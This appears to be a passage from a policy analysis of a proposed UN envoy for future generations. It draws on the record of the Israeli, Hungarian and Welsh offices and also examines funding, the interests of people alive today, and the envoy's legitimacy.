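An envoy who can only advise depends on governments choosing to listen. Wilson and Ware, who support the post, admit that member states might disregard the envoy's recommendations and that the envoy would struggle to hold powerful countries and multinational companies to account. They add that governments do not want strong oversight and so resist giving an envoy much authority.

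The philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen argue that governments that neglect the future have no motive to create an office strong enough to stop them. Kates compares creating such an office to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. Other scholars add that politicians would abolish a strong office once it got in their way. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, tested these claims against eight offices, of which Israel's, Hungary's and Wales's had the strongest designs.

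### Israel: the right to delay

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, held the post until 2006 with up to four staff. The Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016) contains a translation of the law, which covered twelve fields, including the environment, health, the economy and technology. Parliament had to send Shoham every bill. If he decided that a bill mattered for future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to study it. A summary of his opinion then went to the full parliament. He could also demand documents from ministries and state companies, unless a minister objected on grounds such as national security.

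Shoham's right to take time over his opinion on a bill mattered most, because a government in a hurry could not easily wait for it. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, report that he informally threatened a delay to speed up a law bringing disabled children into ordinary schools. He seldom used this power, and when he did, he used it behind the scenes. He wrote that a commissioner who held up bills risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017).

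Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, including amendments to existing laws, and 93 of them succeeded. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024) reports that the average member of the Knesset submitted about ten bills in the same period, of which two or three passed. Shoham's success rate is partly due to his choosing issues on which he could have the most effect, and some of the laws might have passed without him. Even so, this was a lot of legislation for an office with five people and about €400,000 a year.

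When Shoham's term ended, the Speaker did not appoint a successor, although the law required one, and the office formally closed in 2010. Members had complained about its cost and its interference in their work. One said the commission did not separate facts from moral judgements and was "depriving us of our role". A simple majority could change the law, so the office had little protection once members turned against it.

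### Hungary: the right to investigate and suspend

Hungary's parliament went further, voting almost unanimously in 2007 to create an Ombudsman for Future Generations. In May 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, who had 35 staff, most of them lawyers. Supporters had limited the office to environmental matters to win enough votes. Fülöp could investigate complaints, demand confidential information from companies and the government, and suspend administrative measures that harmed the environment until a legal review was complete.

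In one early case, his office prevented a change to the development plan for Budapest's 15th district that would have covered more soil with construction and increased pollution. In its first 18 months, the office handled 422 complaints from citizens and opened 271 investigations. Rose and Hoffmann also credit it with helping to secure state funding for agricultural gene databases. The office's recommendations met resistance when they conflicted with economic interests, and ministries sometimes sent it draft laws late.

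Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to adopt a new constitution. From 2012 the ombudsman was a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and could use his powers only with the Commissioner's agreement. Fülöp resigned that September. The new constitution provides for the deputy's post, but this did not preserve the independence of the original office.

### Wales: the duty to reply

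The Welsh commissioner has weaker powers than Shoham or Fülöp had. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 now requires 56 public bodies to set long-term goals and take reasonable steps to meet them. The commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. A body that receives a recommendation must follow it or explain why it refuses, and the replies are public.

Sophie Howe became the first commissioner in 2016, and Derek Walker replaced her in 2023. Rose and Hoffmann report that health planners now have to focus more on prevention as a direct result of the commissioner's advice. By the office's own count, the Welsh Government had carried out 59% of the recommendations in Howe's 2020 report. The figure was 93% for recommendations on cutting carbon emissions and 24% for those on preventing childhood trauma.

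Outside reviewers are less satisfied. In April 2025 Audit Wales, which checks public spending, concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh parliament found slow and mixed progress and said that the Act lacks the power to hold public bodies to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026).

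Walker, who chairs the international network of offices for future generations, largely agrees about the results. In United Nations University's podcast *Episode 16*, released on 1 December 2026, he discussed why they had been mixed after eleven years and warned that many such offices are under threat. He thinks offices are more likely to last if they have cross-party support and public recognition and concentrate on solutions. Cross-party support at the start is not enough, however, as it did not protect the Israeli and Hungarian offices.

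Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sees an advantage in having only advisory powers. She told Kopča that public bodies speak more honestly to an office that cannot punish them, and that the office's greatest power is public criticism. Howe used this power against a motorway that would have damaged biodiversity. In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, but he has no power to impose one (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

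### Whether stronger powers helped

Rose scored the eight offices on up to 21 features, such as the tools they could use, the branches of government they could reach and their legal basis. The scores measure the offices' formal powers, not how much influence they had.

| Office | Score out of 21 | Most important power or limit | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, ombudsman | 19 | Could suspend harmful measures | Lost independence in 2012 |
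| Israel, commissioner | 15 | Could delay bills | Vacant from 2006, closed in 2010 |
| Hungary, deputy commissioner | 13 | Needs a superior's agreement to act | Still active |
| Wales, commissioner | 12 | Can require a reasoned reply | Still active |
| France, advisory council | 6 | Could do little but advise | Lapsed after one term, 1993–1995 |

Offices with stronger powers seem to have had more effect but also faced more political danger. Shoham could hold up a bill and Fülöp could halt a measure, but within a few years politicians had abolished Shoham's office and weakened Fülöp's. Both countries had created their offices when growth was slow and unemployment was high, although Kates and Jensen's argument implies that politicians would avoid such reforms at those times. The two cases better support the claim that strong offices do not last.

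But weak offices were vulnerable too. The president of the French council resigned in protest at his government's nuclear weapons tests, and nobody filled the council's seats after its first term. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011, partly to save money. Malta's guardians of future generations resigned in 2015 because they had too few resources to do their job, although the government later appointed new ones. All four offices that disappeared or lost their independence did so close to a change of government, so local politics may explain why they did as much as their design does.

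The envoy would resemble the French and British bodies more than the Welsh commissioner. Governments would have no duty to reply to it, and no law would establish the post. Both offices in Rose's sample that were not established by an act of parliament no longer exist. The Welsh commissioner can also remind public bodies of their existing legal duties, whereas the Declaration on Future Generations is not binding.

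This makes the objection stronger against the envoy than against the Welsh commissioner. Supporters could partly meet it by asking governments to respond publicly to the envoy's recommendations, as Welsh bodies must. Public responses, together with the published reviews that Hale and colleagues proposed, would put some pressure on governments without giving the envoy a veto.

### The cost of another senior post

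Appointing an Under-Secretary-General for future generations would add a post at the top of the UN while other staff were losing their jobs. The office would cost little, but delegations that have accepted cuts elsewhere can reasonably ask why this post should be an exception, especially when existing staff can do some of the work.

SOIF answers that governments need not pay. It wrote in 2025 that "philanthropic support exists to fund the post", but named no donor or sum. In October 2024 the British mission to the UN and the Stimson Center held two roundtables on the Declaration. Participants from civil society and the UN stressed the need to raise voluntary funds for the envoy as quickly as possible, according to the Stimson Center's *Generating Impact with the Declaration on Future Generations*.

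The UN has funded an envoy through voluntary contributions before. Its technology envoy's office received about $5.3 million in such contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, according to figures the UN gave its Advisory Committee. This is roughly $1.4 million a year, more than Guterres requested for the future generations envoy. In December 2024, the Committee supported moving six of the office's donor-funded posts, including the envoy's, to the regular budget, but opposed ten new ones. By then, governments had called for a permanent technology office through the Global Digital Compact.

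Private money could let donors shape the office. Two donors, the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supplied 62% of the technology envoy's contributions. This does not show that either steered the work, but staff whose salaries depend on two donors have a reason to choose subjects those donors like. If a foundation worried about AI paid for most of the future generations office, some governments would suspect that AI was getting attention at the expense of water or public debt, even if the envoy had chosen the subjects freely.

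The UN could reduce this risk by pooling money from several governments and foundations, publishing the amounts and refusing gifts tied to a particular subject. Funding commitments would also need to last several years, or the envoy would spend much of their time raising money. SOIF's statement is a useful start, but the post would still need a budget and the Advisory Committee's agreement.

### Poor people alive today

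Money and diplomatic effort spent on people who will live in 2150 are not available for people who are hungry now. If economies keep growing, many future people will be richer than today's poor. Asking a poor country to make sacrifices for them could then mean taking from poorer people to benefit richer ones.

The question of balance that governments had raised with Guterres came up again at the October 2024 roundtables. The Stimson Center's summary records the view that when a budget forces a choice between present and future needs, "today always takes priority". The problem is worse in low- and middle-income countries, where heavy debts and limited access to credit leave little money for long-term investment.

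The summary does not attribute this view to any country, and most of the participating governments it lists were from rich countries. Jamaica, Morocco and Costa Rica were among the exceptions. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what developing countries thought about the Declaration. Supporters can also use it as a partial reply, because if present needs nearly always take priority, a five-person office is unlikely to draw much money away from them.

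Supporters' main reply is that helping future generations is not mainly about rich countries looking after their own descendants, because most future people will be born in poorer countries, as Policy Brief 1 points out. *Practicing intergenerational justice and protecting the rights of future generations* (Colunga Lozano, 2021) cites UN projections that 85% of the world's people in 2100 will live in Africa or Asia, and only 8% in Europe and North America.

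This answers a complaint about which countries benefit, but a government may still have to choose between its living citizens and its future ones. Suppose Nigeria's government can afford either malaria nets this year or flood defences that will matter most in 2080. Both would help Nigerians, but the people who need the nets cannot wait. Richer countries could ease the choice by paying for some of the flood defences. The legal scholar Laura Westra argues that richer countries have obligations to developing countries, which cannot meet their own obligations to later generations without this help.

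The Israeli and Hungarian offices often worked on problems where present and future people had similar interests. Shoham agreed to speak for living children as well as the unborn, and the law on disabled children helped pupils already at school. Fülöp's office wrote that protecting the environment for people now "largely overlaps" with representing future generations. Such work requires little sacrifice from people alive today, but a separate advocate for the unborn is also least needed for it.

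### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Unlike voters, future people cannot appoint a representative or dismiss one who gets their interests wrong. The philosopher Anja Karnein, as summarised by Colunga Lozano, calls these problems of authorisation and accountability. Because future people cannot confirm or dispute what an envoy says, governments would have to accept without proof the envoy's claim to speak for them. Colunga Lozano reports that Rio+20 dropped the high commissioner because of doubts that one office could represent later generations from every country.

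A further difficulty is that today's policies affect who will be born. A country that builds railways instead of motorways changes where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Someone born into a polluted country in 2100 might never have existed under a cleaner policy, which makes it hard to say that the pollution left that person worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Lukas Meyer sets out one answer, which is that we harm future people if our actions leave them below a standard of life that we owe them, whoever they turn out to be.

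An envoy could work from such a threshold without claiming to know what future people will want. Nobody can say whether the people of 2150 will prefer cities or villages, but they will need clean water, food and breathable air. Shoham similarly opposed decisions that would severely narrow future generations' choices, without trying to define their particular interests. This reasoning applies most clearly to catastrophic risk, since extinction would eliminate those choices entirely.

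Trying to keep options open for future generations is less helpful when every choice closes off something. A nuclear power station may limit climate change but leave waste that remains dangerous for thousands of years, and an envoy would have to judge which matters more. Graham Smith, a political scientist whose work Rose discusses, suggests that offices for future generations involve panels of ordinary citizens in their work. A panel could show whether the envoy's judgement seems reasonable to a range of living people, but it could not confirm what future people would think.

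Living people can also decide they want such an office. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Survey on Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (2024) asked people in six countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, about such institutions. Popular choices included expert councils and a power to sue governments that neglect future generations. This is some evidence of public consent to such institutions, though not to a UN envoy in particular.

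The envoy's lack of power makes the problem of legitimacy less serious. Members of the Knesset resented a commissioner who could interfere with their work, but an envoy who only gives advice would leave decisions to governments. A right to delay UN decisions would address the complaint that the office is weak, but it would also give governments more reason to question the envoy's legitimacy.

### From youth envoy to Youth Office

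Wilson and Ware hope that a weak envoy would gain authority as the UN's youth envoy did. The General Assembly created the Youth Office by resolution in 2022. An Assistant Secretary-General heads it, one rank below the level Guterres wanted for the future generations envoy. It opened in 2023 with posts in the regular budget, and Guterres kept all of them when he revised the 2026 budget.

The youth post gained rank, staff and more secure funding, but no power over governments. Its history is good evidence that a small UN office can become established, but much weaker evidence that an adviser can become a regulator.

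Unlike the unborn, young people can also lobby their own governments and speak at UN meetings, and many can vote. The youth envoy was already at work when governments decided to create a larger office, so diplomats could judge the post by its holders' record. The Advisory Committee stopped the future generations office before it opened, and supporters now have to make their case during much deeper budget cuts than in 2022.

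The technology envoy also began with a small office and later gained a permanent one. In both cases, the Secretary-General had an envoy in place before governments agreed to make the work permanent. No envoy for future generations is in place yet.
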